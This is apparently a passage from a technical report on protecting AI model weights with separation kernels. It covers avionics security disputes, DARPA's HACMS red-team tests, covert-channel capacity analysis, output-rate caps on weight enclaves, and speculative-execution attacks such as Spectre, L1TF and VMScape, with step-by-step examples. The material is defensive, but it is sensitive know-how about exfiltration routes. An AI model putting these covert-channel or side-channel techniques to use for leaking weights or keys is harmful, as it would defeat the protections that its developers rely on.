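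Some flaws also never enter the catalogue because a vendor tells only its customers about them. This is as true of PikeOS as of INTEGRITY-178, so a buyer should ask both vendors for their private records of flaws and fixes.

Passing an evaluation against skilled attackers is better evidence of security than a clean record. Green Hills says that INTEGRITY-178 tuMP is part of a Collins Aerospace training system that met the NSA's "Raise the Bar" standards for guards between networks of different classification. Those standards are meant for guards under persistent attack, and this certification is more recent than the kernel's 2011 certificate. But Green Hills is describing its own product, and the result applies to the whole guard rather than to the kernel in other settings.

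AI systems may make a clean record less reassuring. Researchers usually have to work out how closed software works from the compiled program, which can take an expert weeks. If AI systems can do much of this work, obscurity protects a kernel less, and a state that wanted to steal weights could probably obtain a copy of the kernel. Anthropic's reports of flaws in seL4 are not direct evidence about INTEGRITY-178 or PikeOS. A laboratory considering either kernel could reasonably ask the vendor to let experts search the source code with the best AI tools available.

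### The dispute over the Boeing 787

The Boeing 787 runs many of its functions, including hydraulics and landing gear control, on shared computers in partitions that VxWorks 653 keeps apart. In 2019, Ruben Santamarta of the security firm IOActive argued that an attacker might reach the network connecting these computers from a much less trusted part of the aircraft. He had found some of the aircraft's software on a Boeing server open to the internet.

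IOActive's *Arm IDA and Cross Check* (2019) describes three networks. The open network connects to passenger entertainment, satellite links and airport wireless. The isolated network serves more trusted devices, and the common data network links the aircraft's own systems. A cabinet of gateway equipment joins the three, so the separation depends on three controls:

- a firewall that limits which traffic from the open network can go further;
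- a maintenance server with its own packet filter;
- a final filter that allows traffic into the common data network only along routes fixed in a configuration file.

Santamarta found the flaws in the maintenance server. Honeywell built its software on VxWorks 6.2, an ordinary version that was neither partitioned nor certified. Several network services had memory errors, and a flaw in how the kernel handled requests could give a program more privileges than it should have. IOActive also found that the firewall's rules were at Level E, which is a strange choice if the rules help keep attackers out of the flight systems.

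Even an attacker who controlled the server could use only the routes configured in the final filter, which works much like a separation kernel's flow policy. But IOActive says those included routes for maintenance and for loading software onto safety-critical units. A short list of permitted flows gives little protection if one of them lets the sender replace the receiver's software. A laboratory would face the same problem if it let research tooling send software updates to the partition that holds the weights.

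Boeing rejected IOActive's conclusion. Boeing and Honeywell confirmed the flaws were in the code, but Boeing said they could not build a working attack. Its engineers told The Register (*WTF is Boeing on?*, 2019) that they had tested the scenario in the laboratory and on a real 787, that hardware filters let data but not commands pass between the networks, and that Boeing had fixed the bugs. A spokesperson called IOActive's presentation "irresponsible and misleading".

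Santamarta had no aircraft to test on, and he acknowledged in his talk that he had confirmed the flaws but not that anyone could exploit them. IOActive complained that Boeing would not share which software version it had tested, how it had tested it or what its protections were. In *The guy with rudimentary tools who hyped things* (2022), a post on his blog Reversemode, Santamarta writes that he signed a confidentiality agreement to get technical discussions with Boeing, but that none followed.

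Boeing's test on a real 787 is better evidence about the whole aircraft than an analysis of one server's code, but outsiders can't check the test. A well-funded state might also succeed where Boeing's engineers failed to build an attack. The flaws are not in dispute, and they were in the equipment that connects the partitioned computers to the outside world.

### Later avionics research

In 2021, Santamarta found software for the AFD-3700, a Collins cockpit display, on a public support website. The display was a stronger test of certification than the 787 server because it was certified to Level A. It runs LynxOS-178, an operating system that is supposed to keep critical and non-critical programs in separate partitions. *Reverse Engineering of DAL-A Certified Avionics* (Santamarta, 2022) analyses the display's design, and Santamarta reports on his blog that he found vulnerabilities in it.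 He also says that Collins manoeuvred to prevent a test in a controlled environment.

These vulnerabilities show that Level A does not guarantee security. They would matter much more as evidence about separation if they let software in one partition interfere with another, but Santamarta doesn't say in his blog post whether they do. He had found no earlier public security research on LynxOS-178, another sign of how little attention outsiders have given to certified kernels.

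Dorigatti, Strohmeier and Neuhaus attacked the links between avionics computers, showing that they could feed pilots false information by manipulating data on an aircraft's internal wiring. it4sec, a security newsletter, notes that these attacks need physical access to the wiring. A separation kernel can't prevent them, since it controls only what happens inside its own computer. The receiving computer would need a way to check that messages are genuine.

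According to IOActive, a team led by the US Department of Homeland Security remotely broke into an older Boeing 757 on the ground in 2016, within 48 hours of getting access to it. Boeing said the test had found no cyber vulnerabilities in the aircraft. The technical details were still classified in 2019, so outsiders could not tell which component had failed.

### HACMS

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the best public test of a separation design against informed attackers. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) used two aircraft, a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. Each had a mission computer for communications and the camera, and a separate flight computer. The attackers, or red team, came from the research firm Draper and the penetration testing firm AIS, and tested the software at the end of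 each 18-month phase (Aviation Today, 2016).

The red team broke into the original helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory problems in third-party components, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018). *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the team could have crashed the helicopter or flown it anywhere.

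Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer's software, which was 87,000 lines of C++ running on Linux, in stages. They first put the whole system in a virtual machine on top of seL4. This step alone added no security. Next they split the system into partitions with narrow channels between them. Finally, they rewrote the most important parts, such as communications and encryption, in a language that prevents memory errors. The camera software stayed on Linux in its own partition.

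The red team had the design documents, source code and compiled programs. DARPA's *HACMS* says that the team had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter and failed. DARPA then gave the team control of the camera partition to simulate a successful break-in. In February 2017, the team repeated the attack during a flight with people on board.

| Starting point | What attackers could do | What they could not do |
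|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter's unprotected Wi-Fi | Interrupt the camera | Reach the flight control interface or the encryption component |
| Compromised USB device on the helicopter | Introduce a virus through the data-logging software | Spread it to the rest of the mission software |
| Full control of the helicopter's camera partition | Send false data to the mission software, which checked it | Take over other partitions or change the helicopter's route |

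The quadcopter's result comes from Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). Cofer and colleagues report that the red team found no exploitable flaws in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. DARPA also took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2021. Gernot Heiser (2021), who leads the group that built seL4 and so is not an independent source, reported that nobody there broke in.

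These results are encouraging for a laboratory because the red team started from a realistic position, with full knowledge of the system and control of one partition. The helicopter's flight computer also supports the MILS approach. It still ran VxWorks, which was not formally verified, and the designers accepted this because the mission computer separated it from the outside world.

DARPA overstates the case in saying that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera partition. The proofs covered the kernel and parts of its configuration, but the argument that the whole system was secure remained informal. At the time, seL4's full chain of proofs applied only to a 32-bit Arm processor, and the helicopter's original mission computer used an x86 chip. If Boeing kept that chip, much of the proof did not apply to the helicopter as flown.

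The test also left out some attacks that would matter more to a laboratory. The designers excluded radio jamming, which is reasonable for an aircraft, and assumed that the encryption was sound. seL4's proofs did not cover timing channels. Most importantly, the red team was mainly trying to take control of an aircraft, and the pilots would have noticed if it had succeeded. A thief who wanted model weights could leave the machine working normally and send the data out slowly. The HACMS designers did require that encryption keys stay secret, but the failed attempt to hijack a helicopter did not thoroughly test whether a partition could leak data.

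## How fast could data leak through covert channels between partitions?

A thief could secretly move weights out of a partition through a covert channel, a route for data that nobody intended for communication. Programs that share a computer can nearly always affect each other in some way, so an engineer has to consider how fast the remaining channels are and how large the secret is. At 100 bits per second, a rate that US guidance from the 1980s called high, leaking one terabyte of weights would take about 2,500 years, while leaking an encryption key would take less than three seconds.

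### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973) introduced the term "covert channel" in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Wrong answers would give the customer evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves none. Stealing model weights may also leave no evidence, because copying the weights does not change the original.

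Lampson listed several ways for the data to get out. The program could save it in a file, send it as a message or encode it in the bill that the owner receives for the program's use. It could also use the disk more or less heavily, so that another program of the owner's could detect the change in the machine's speed. His subtlest example used file locks. Suppose the operating system refuses to open a file that another program already has open. Two programs can then pass a bit using three files, without writing to any of them:

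1. The sender opens the first file to signal a 1, or leaves it closed to signal a 0. It then opens the second file to show that the bit is ready.
2. The receiver finds the second file open, checks whether the first is open, and opens the third to acknowledge the bit.
3. The sender closes the second file and the receiver closes the third, which leaves both ready for the next bit.

This is a storage channel, in which one program changes something the computer stores and another reads it, directly or indirectly. In a timing channel, one program changes how long something takes for another. The earlier timetable in which partition A received B's unused time had a timing channel, and a shared pool of kernel memory creates a storage channel. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, Gligor (1993) notes that the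 two kinds of channel do not differ fundamentally in theory. The file-lock programs, for example, could drop the second and third files if they agreed to send and read a bit at fixed times on a clock.

The customer could block every leak by forbidding the program to call any other program, including the operating system, but few useful programs could run that way. Lampson's more practical rule was to let the customer decide in advance what each channel would carry. The bill could follow a published price, and the operating system could slow the program down or make needless disk accesses so that its load on the machine matched a set pattern. A strict partition timetable works the same way, since B's window lasts 30 ms however much work B has. Lampson recognised that this could waste computing resources, and suggested limiting the leak rate instead for customers who could accept some leakage.

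### Finding a channel and measuring it

Gligor describes a method called the shared resource matrix. The analyst lists every operation that the kernel offers, then records which shared resources each operation reads or changes. For a simple, imaginary kernel, the matrix might look like this:

| Operation | Free kernel memory | Next process number | Start of the next partition's window |
|---|---|---|---|
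| Create a process | Reads and changes | Reads and changes | |
| Delete a process | Changes | | |
| Stop before the window ends | | | Changes |
| Read the clock | | | Reads |

A column is suspicious if one partition can change the resource and another can read it, so all three columns here need attention. A resource that every partition can read but none can change, such as the kernel's version number, is harmless.

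The analyst also has to find indirect reads. For example, if the kernel refuses messages when free memory runs low, a partition can learn something about free memory by sending a message. The analyst then discards flows that the flow policy permits, that carry no useful information, or that begin and end in the same process. Some of the remaining flows turn out to be impossible to exploit, so the analyst tries to construct a working method of sending data through each one.

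Finding covert channels takes a lot of skilled work. According to Gligor, one automated analysis of SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, produced 68 suspected illegal flows, only 14 of which caused covert channels. Analysing the source code of Secure Xenix, a hardened version of Unix, by hand took two programmer-years. Manuals are a poor substitute for source code. For one variable in Secure Xenix, an automated search of the code found about twice as many relevant operations as a search of the manuals. A laboratory that bought a closed-source kernel would therefore need access to the code or the vendor's own analysis.

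The next step is to estimate the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry data without errors. Suppose the sender can make $r$ signals a second, each a 0 or a 1, and other activity on the machine causes the receiver to misread each one with probability $p$. Standard information theory gives the capacity as:

$$C = r\,(1 - H(p)), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With ten signals a second and no errors, the capacity is 10 bits per second. The capacity falls to about 5.3 if the receiver misreads one signal in ten, and to about 0.3 if the receiver misreads four in ten. The capacity reaches zero only when $p$ is one half, where the receiver does no better than guessing. Lampson argued, without the formula, that a suitable code can get data through as long as the sender has some effect on the machine, however slight.

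An engineer can then deal with the channel in three ways:

- **Remove it.** Fixed memory quotas close the memory channel, and a strict timetable closes the one that depends on when a window starts. Both waste resources.
- **Slow it down.** The kernel can add delays, run needless work to create noise, or choose process numbers at random.
- **Audit it.** The kernel can log the operations that the channel uses, so that someone can spot a suspicious pattern. This works only for channels that the analyst has already found.

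Changing the kernel cannot remove every channel. Gligor points out that programs running at the same time on different processors can slow each other down by competing for the connection to memory, regardless of the kernel's specification. Processor caches and speculative execution create similar problems.

Several slow channels can also add up to a fast one. A sender that uses ten channels in parallel, each carrying 10 bits per second, can leak 100 bits per second in total, so an analyst who approves each channel separately can underestimate the leak.

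### Leaks in the ARINC 653 standard

Some channels come from the standard that a kernel follows. In *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels*, Zhao and colleagues wrote a formal model of the ARINC 653 standard in Isabelle/HOL and tried to prove that it prevented unauthorised flows. They then compared the model with the source code of VxWorks 653 and two open-source kernels, XtratuM and POK. They found six flaws in the standard and the kernels that could leak information.

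One covert channel arises when a queuing port fills up, which lets the receiver pass information back to the sender. The ARINC 653 standard requires the kernel to report a full queue, so a kernel can implement the standard correctly and still permit a flow that the configuration forbids. To close this channel, the kernel would have to discard messages without notifying the sender.

Another covert channel arises if all partitions draw process numbers from the same sequence. If a partition creates two processes and receives the numbers 12 and 15, this reveals that other partitions created two processes in between, and one of them could have varied how many it created to send a signal. This channel would probably be slow, since ARINC 653 partitions create their processes while starting up. Numbering each partition's processes separately is an easy way to remove it.

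These results are a good argument for formal analysis. Aircraft makers had relied on ARINC 653 for years, and a program's crash or time overrun would never reveal a leak through process numbers. However, the analysis could find only channels involving things in the model.

### What rate did the US government accept?

The US Department of Defense's security criteria of the 1980s, which the department adopted as a standard in 1985, included *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. It set three rates:

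| Rate | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | High; a system with such a channel should not be called secure |
| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most uses |
| Above 1 bit every 10 seconds | The system should be able to audit the channel's use where possible |

The 100-bit figure came from the speed of computer terminals, on the reasoning that a system could hardly be secure if it leaked data as fast as a common device displayed it. The lower limit was a compromise, because slowing a channel often slows the computer for everyone.

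These rates made sense when the typical secret was a document. A page of 3,000 characters takes four minutes to leak at 100 bits per second and nearly seven hours at 1 bit per second. But the rates don't measure harm, because leaking a short secret can do more damage than leaking a long one.

In the SKPP, the Information Assurance Directorate required a maximum capacity for storage and timing channels between partitions but let each vendor set the figure. The vendor had to search for channels systematically and estimate their worst-case capacity, and NSA evaluators then tested a selection of the results. Despite this demanding process, a kernel with a fast channel could still pass if the vendor declared a high enough limit.

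Much like Green Hills, the SKPP dealt with the remaining risk by assuming that customers who could not tolerate the leaks would run only software they could trust not to exploit them. For the valuable data the profile was meant to protect, that software would need about the same assurance as the kernel, EAL6+, which research tooling could never meet.

Newer US rules put less emphasis on covert channels. The current catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency, still includes covert channel analysis, and organisations that adopt this control must estimate each channel's maximum rate. But according to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, the control is not in the low, moderate or high baselines, the standard sets of controls from which agencies start. An organisation could therefore meet even the high baseline without looking for covert channels.

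### Leaking a terabyte

Weights are much easier to protect from slow leaks than documents are. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from a think tank that studies AI policy, argues that their terabyte-scale size makes them harder to smuggle out covertly and impossible for a person to memorise. One terabyte is $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits, so the time to leak it is that number divided by the rate:

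| Rate | 256-bit key | 1 MB of source code | 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit/s | 4.3 minutes | 93 days | 250,000 years |
| 100 bit/s | 2.6 seconds | 22 hours | 2,500 years |
| 1 Mbit/s | Under a millisecond | 8 seconds | 93 days |
| 1 Gbit/s | Under a microsecond | 8 milliseconds | 2.2 hours |

The earlier timetable channel, at about 50 bits per second, would take some 5,000 years to leak the weights. A laboratory could reasonably ignore this channel if it had only one machine and the weights were its only secret.

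But a thief who controlled 1,000 of a laboratory's machines could have each leak a different part of the model. At 100 bits per second each, the theft would take about 2.5 years, or 93 days with 10,000 machines. The attacker in the SL5 draft can spend years on an operation, so a limit that looks very safe for one machine may be inadequate for a cluster. The thief would still have to compromise all those machines and collect the data without anyone noticing, which is much harder than compromising one.

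Encryption keys need different treatment from weights because they are short enough to leak through even a very slow channel. Suppose a laboratory stores its encrypted weights on an ordinary file server and decrypts them in a partition that leaks 100 bits per second. A thief could copy the encrypted file over a fast network and get the 256-bit key through the covert channel in under three seconds. Even at one bit every ten seconds, the key would leak in 43 minutes, so no practical limit on the channel's rate would prevent the theft. The laboratory should therefore keep the key out of any partition that might leak, for example in hardware that uses the key to decrypt data but never releases it. It could also protect the encrypted file almost as carefully as the plaintext weights.

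### Limiting everything that leaves

A laboratory can avoid having to find every channel by limiting the total amount of data that can leave. Suppose it wants the theft of a one-terabyte model to take at least a year, or about $3.16 \times 10^7$ seconds. The limit is:

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{3.16 \times 10^{7}\ \text{s}} \approx 250{,}000\ \text{bits per second}$$

The allowable leak rate is far higher than the limits of the 1980s, and it rises with the size of the model. For a five-terabyte model, it would be about 1.25 Mbit/s.

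In control SC-7(10) of their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues propose a hardware cap on the rate at which data can leave each Weight Enclave. The cap would hold even if a thief had taken over the software inside and nobody had detected the theft. The draft also calls for monitoring outgoing traffic, including checks for data hidden inside legitimate messages, with the cap as the last defence if monitoring fails. It leaves the cap's value as an open question, to be settled according to the model's size and the expected attacker.

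The cap would limit the harm from covert channels between partitions. Suppose weight-handling code and research tooling ran on the same machine, and a covert channel between them carried 1 Gbit/s. The tooling could obtain the weights in a few hours, but it would need a year to send them out under a cap of 250 kbit/s. This works only if the cap covers every way out of the machine. IAPS notes that weights could also leave through a data centre's management network, which administrators use to control machines remotely.

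Legitimate transfers would face the same limit. A laboratory would need at least a year to copy its own model to another site over the network, so Thiergart and colleagues propose that staff carry large amounts of data on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

The proposal assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. This depends on how heavily the laboratory uses the model. At about four bytes per token, one terabyte equals 250 billion tokens, and a cap of 250 kbit/s allows about 7,800 tokens a second. A few dozen researchers reading a model's answers would stay well below this. A thousand AI agents each producing 50 tokens a second would generate 1.6 Mbit/s, more than six times the cap. A public service with 10,000 simultaneous users at the same speed would need 16 Mbit/s, and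 at that rate a thief could remove the whole model in under six days.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the outgoing data. Software inside the enclave could send only a model's answer, without its intermediate reasoning, or combine many results into a summary. A powerful model could also send out a short experiment plan for less capable models to carry out elsewhere. Compressing text would help as well. These measures seem workable for internal research, the draft's main concern, but they could not reduce a large public service's output enough to fit under such a low cap.

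### Smaller thefts

The calculation above assumes that a thief needs all the weights in their original form. More generally, if $S$ is the model's size in bits, $f$ the fraction that the thief needs, $k$ the factor by which the thief can compress it and $C$ the cap, the theft takes:

$$T = \frac{f\,S}{k\,C}$$

The most straightforward objection is that weights can be compressed. Developers commonly store each weight with fewer bits, with some loss of accuracy. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes $k$ equal to 4, so a theft that should have taken a year takes three months. A laboratory should therefore base the cap on the smallest version of the model that a thief would want, which in this example means about 63 kbit/s.

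Partial theft seems less serious if the thief has no similar model, because a model with half its layers missing is close to useless without a lot more training. It is more serious if the thief already has one. Developers can adapt a model by training a small set of additional weights, sometimes less than a gigabyte. If a laboratory adapted a publicly available model this way, a thief would need only the additional weights, and one gigabyte would leak in about nine hours under a 250 kbit/s cap.

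A thief could also imitate a model without stealing its weights by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. A cap of 250 kbit/s would let through about 675 million tokens a day, and a thief who collected them for a few months might have enough to train a useful imitation, though probably one weaker than the original. The thief would have to get hold of the outputs after they left the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues recognise the problem and count a model's outputs among the assets that need protection. But a cap applies equally to a researcher's legitimate answers and a thief's training data, so a laboratory would also need to control who can see the outputs and how many each person can collect.

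The cap also gives almost no protection to research code. The draft lists AI research and software as critical assets, yet a megabyte of source code would leak in 32 seconds at the 250 kbit/s limit. To protect code and keys, a laboratory would still have to close the covert channels or keep the secrets out of any partition that a thief could reach.

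## Do shared processor cores and speculative execution break the partitions?

Both can break the partitions. Partitions that run at the same time on different cores slow each other down, which endangers an aircraft if its flight control program runs late. Software can also use those delays, and the traces that speculative execution leaves in the processor, to read or pass on secrets. Aviation regulators now have detailed guidance on delay. The best software defence against leakage is fully effective only when partitions take turns using the whole processor, and it needs hardware support that most processors lack.

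### What cores share

A strict timetable separates partitions on a single core because only one runs at a time. If partition A runs on core 1 while B runs on core 2, each still gets its full time window, but the window guarantees only time on a core, and the cores share most of the rest of the chip.

The largest cache usually serves every core, so B can push A's data out of it and force A to fetch the data from main memory again. *Towards Predictable Real-Time Performance on Multi-Core Platforms* (2016) also identifies the memory controller, the buses and the memory banks as shared resources. A bank can have only one row of data open at a time, so two programs that use different rows of the same bank repeatedly delay each other. A core's private cache is not fully isolated either, because when two cores hold copies of the same data and one changes it, the hardware has to check the other's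 cache for an outdated copy.

In *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics*, VanderLeest and Thompson (2021) cite a study in which a carefully tuned attack on the shared cache slowed a program by a factor of 300. At that rate, a task that normally takes 1 ms would need 300 ms, or three frames of the earlier 100 ms timetable. On one customer's eight-core machine, they started a program that put a heavy load on the cache from a single core, and the entire operating system stalled until they killed it. They work for Rapita, which sells timing tests, and both cases involved software written to cause trouble, but an attacker could write the same software.

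To test for interference between cores, an engineer times a small program that uses one shared resource heavily, then times it again while copies run on the other cores. If the time doesn't change, the resource is probably well partitioned. If it does, the engineer runs the real application alongside the same copies to see how late it could finish. Engineers can miss resources that need testing, because chips contain parts that their makers don't document. Effects can also combine unpredictably. If one resource slows a program by 5% and another slows it by 7%, the two together might slow it by 7%, 12% or more.

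### From CAST-32A to AC 20-193

Regulators first addressed this through the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), which published a position paper, CAST-32, in 2014 and a revision, CAST-32A, in 2016. The revision was coordinated among authorities in the Americas, Europe and Asia but was not official policy. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) turned the paper's approach into formal guidance, and the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (AC 20-193) followed in January 2024. According to Green Hills Software's *AC 20-193 Overview*, the two documents are substantially identical. Neither is compulsory, although a manufacturer that uses another method under EASA's rules must show an equivalent level of safety.

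The guidance applies to processors with two or more active cores that run software at Levels A to C. At Levels A and B, the developer has to:

- document the processor, its settings and the software on each core;
- find the interference channels, meaning any property of the platform that could let one program disturb another, and verify the remedy for each;
- show that the software's worst-case demands don't exceed what the chip can supply;
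- test the software with everything running in its final configuration;
- detect failures inside the processor and contain them.

Robust partitioning lets a developer test each application separately instead of testing them all together, which was the original appeal of partitioning. To claim robust partitioning for time, the developer must show that no partition uses more than its allotted execution time, whether the other cores are idle or all busy.

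The FAA's guidance does not cover simultaneous multithreading, in which a core runs two threads at once, or moving software between cores while the system runs. Both are routine on servers. The FAA left out multithreading because industry and regulators did not know enough about it. The guidance also exempts interactions with cores that serve only as graphics processors under another core's control, so it gives little help with GPUs. *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) is an attempt to extend the analysis to such accelerators.

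Interference is also harder to analyze on processors with more cores. Mercury, a maker of military computers, judged that certifying processors with more than eight cores "doesn't seem practical" because the paths for interference multiply, and it limited its own choice to four cores. An AI laboratory wouldn't need an aviation certificate, but it would face the same problem if it tried to list every interaction on a server chip with dozens of cores.

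### Budgets, cache shares and timetables

Rapita Systems lists several remedies, including disabling hardware, partitioning the cache and monitoring bandwidth. Cache partitioning reserves part of the shared cache for each core or partition. With a bandwidth budget, the kernel measures each core's memory use over short periods and pauses a core that has used up its allowance. An engineer can also arrange the schedule so that two heavy users of memory never run at the same time, or so that one partition has every core during its window.

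INTEGRITY-178 tuMP, the multicore version of Green Hills Software's kernel, lets an engineer assign applications to chosen sets of cores and limit each core's memory bandwidth. Green Hills says the kernel's security evidence includes a covert channel analysis and a vulnerability analysis for the customer's hardware. The company's security overview does not mention speculative execution, so a buyer would have to ask whether those analyses cover it.

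These remedies suit safety better than security. If B's budget lets it use up to 20% of the memory bandwidth, A's engineer can plan for that so that A always meets its deadlines. But malicious software in B can still signal to A by varying its traffic below the limit, much as it could with unused time in the earlier timetable.

Intel processors have a feature that approximately limits each core's memory bandwidth. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) call it a step in the right direction but not enough to stop covert channels.

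### How discarded work leaves a trace

Speculative execution creates a different kind of leak. To avoid waiting, a processor starts work before establishing whether the program needs it. If the program doesn't need the work, the processor discards the results, but the work has already changed the cache.

Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, in *Rain*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, give a standard example in three lines of code:

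```
if (index < ARRAY_SIZE)
    x = A[index];
    y = B[4096*x];
```

The first line prevents anyone from reading past the end of the list A. An attacker who can choose `index` gets around it as follows:

1. The attacker runs the code many times with valid values, so the processor learns to expect the check to pass.
2. The attacker then supplies a value that points beyond A, at a secret byte. Suppose the byte is 83. Before the check finishes, the processor guesses that it will pass, reads 83, and loads position 4096 × 83 of B into the cache.
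3. The check fails, and the processor discards `x` and `y`. As far as the program can tell, nothing happened.
4. The attacker times how long it takes to read each of the 256 positions in B that the byte could have selected. Position 83 is fast because it is already in the cache.

An attacker who can't read B directly can fill the cache beforehand and see which of their own data the processor pushed out.

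Spectre makes the victim's own code access a secret during speculative execution. Meltdown, disclosed with it in 2018, exploited processors that let a program's speculative instructions use data from kernel memory before enforcing the rule against reading it.

### Why a correct proof doesn't help

A proof of functional correctness would accept the three-line example, because the check works and the program never keeps a value it shouldn't have. seL4's proofs assume an ideal processor without timing. On that processor, a wrong guess doesn't change the registers or memory, so the proofs still hold even though a real processor leaks information. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) gives a formal model of the relevant hardware that researchers could link to those proofs.

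L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), also from 2018, undermines the even more basic argument that partition B's memory is safe from partition A because A's page table has no valid entry that leads to it. Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation stop translating an address when they reach an invalid entry, but they still check the first-level data cache for the physical address written there. If the data is in that cache, speculative instructions can use it.

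An operating system in a virtual machine writes its own page tables, so it can put any physical address in an invalid entry. The attack bypasses the hypervisor's second set of tables, which should confine the machine. A partition that hosts Linux this way could do the same. A small program running directly on a separation kernel can't edit its page table, so the attack would be much harder.

### Leaks between virtual machines in 2025 and 2026

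Cloud providers responded to L1TF by clearing the first-level cache before a virtual machine runs and by letting two virtual machines share a core only if they trust each other. Hertogh and colleagues showed that this left a gap because the hypervisor still shares cores with its guests. The code they exploited has only the first two lines of the example above. Programmers had considered such code harmless because nothing in it passes the secret on, and it is still very common.

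The attacker's virtual machine uses both threads of one core. One thread calls the hypervisor in a way that makes the hypervisor speculatively load another customer's data into the first-level cache, and the other thread reads the data out with L1TF. On Google Cloud, the researchers obtained the encryption key of a web server in another virtual machine in 15 hours on average, with no inside information about Google's software. They attacked only their own machines, on hosts rented for their sole use, but both providers said that shared hosts run the same hardware and software.

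On Amazon's cloud, the same technique yielded only harmless data about the host. Amazon's hypervisor keeps customers' sensitive memory out of its own address space, so speculative execution in the hypervisor can't reach it. A separation kernel could do the same, since it rarely needs to read its partitions' data. Neither company's monitoring detected the attack.

The second result, VMScape, came from ETH Zurich in September 2025. A processor's branch predictor guesses which code a program will jump to next. Openwall (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that on all AMD Zen processors the predictor does not distinguish between the host and a guest. A guest can therefore train it to misdirect QEMU, the host program that emulates devices for virtual machines, and read QEMU's memory. SC Media reports that the whole attack took under 13 minutes, including 128 seconds to extract a disk encryption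 key, and succeeded 43% of the time.

| | L1TF Reloaded | VMScape |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | Intel, up to Coffee Lake | AMD Zen 1 to 5 and Intel Coffee Lake |
| What the attacker reads | Another virtual machine's memory | The memory of QEMU on the host |
| Measured speed | One web server key in 15 hours on average | 32 bytes per second on AMD Zen 4 |
| Fixes | A Linux patch that removes the code fragment; at Google, also stricter isolation of the hypervisor's memory | Clearing the branch predictor at selected moments |

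*New Spectre Branch Target Injection (Spectre-BTI) Attack Primitives On CPUs* (Semiconductor Engineering, 2025) is the source for VMScape's speed and the list of affected processors. It also reports that the fix reduces performance only slightly in common cases. Intel (2025) advised customers to install the Linux updates, which apply Intel's existing defences to programs like QEMU.

At 32 bytes per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 1,000 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take one second, so these flaws mainly threaten keys. INTEGRITY-178 tuMP runs its virtualisation layer outside the kernel, as Linux does with QEMU. That keeps the kernel small, but the layer would need protection from a guest that trains the branch predictor.

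### Time protection on seL4

Ge and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to stop such channels in a separation kernel. They proposed time protection, in which the kernel divides every shared part of the processor between partitions or wipes it before the next partition runs, and built it into an experimental version of seL4.

Each core's smallest caches, its branch predictor and its store of recent address translations are too small or awkward to divide, so the kernel wipes them at each switch. It divides the larger caches by colouring. The position of data in these caches depends partly on its physical address, so each page of memory can only ever occupy one region, or colour. For a cache of size $S$ with $w$ places for each set of addresses, and pages of size $P$, the number of colours is:

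$$\frac{S}{wP}$$

The researchers' Intel chip had a 256 KB second-level cache with 8 places per set and 4 KB pages, which gives 8 colours. If the kernel gives the weight partition memory of four colours and the tooling partition memory of the other four, neither partition can displace the other's data in that cache. The 32 KB first-level cache has only one colour, so the kernel has to wipe it.

Wiping a cache creates another channel because the processor must first save any changed data, so the switch takes longer when a partition has changed more. The kernel therefore pads every switch to a fixed length. In *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), the system's designer chooses the padding for each partition, long enough to cover both the slowest wipe and a late kernel call. The padding would also hide the "jitter" that Green Hills describes.

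The kernel's own code can leak data between partitions even when they have separate cache colours. In one test, a sender made different kernel calls while a receiver watched which parts of the cache the kernel had used, and data got through at 395 bits per second. In response, the researchers gave each partition its own copy of the kernel and blocked each partition's device interrupts while another was running.

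Ge and colleagues measured what remained in thousandths of a bit per signal, along with the highest reading that noise alone would normally produce. A reading above that level is evidence of a leak. These are the results for the Intel chip:

| Shared part | Unprotected | With time protection | Noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Address translations | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
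| Branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Kernel code | 790 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

The second-level cache still leaked. Ge and colleagues attributed this to the prefetcher, a circuit that loads data the program seems likely to need next, because turning it off cut the reading to 6.4. With the prefetcher on, if the sender could signal every 2 ms, as in the kernel test, the channel would carry about 25 bits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in ten seconds. The researchers treat any reading below 1 as negligible, which is fair for weights, but if the kernel channel's last 0.6 is a real leak, it would still reveal a key in about 14 minutes.

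The defence slowed programs only slightly. Wiping the first-level caches took at most 27 microseconds on the Intel chip, or under 0.3% of a 10 ms window, while wiping every cache took about 5%. The Intel test programs ran between 0.1% and 5.5% slower with half the cache and padded switches. One program on the Arm chip ran faster because the attacker could no longer displace its data from the cache.

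### Help from the processor

Time protection needs a way to clear all the state stored in a core, but the Intel chip had no instruction for clearing only the first-level caches. Ge and colleagues instead filled those caches with other data, a method that relied on guesses about undocumented hardware.

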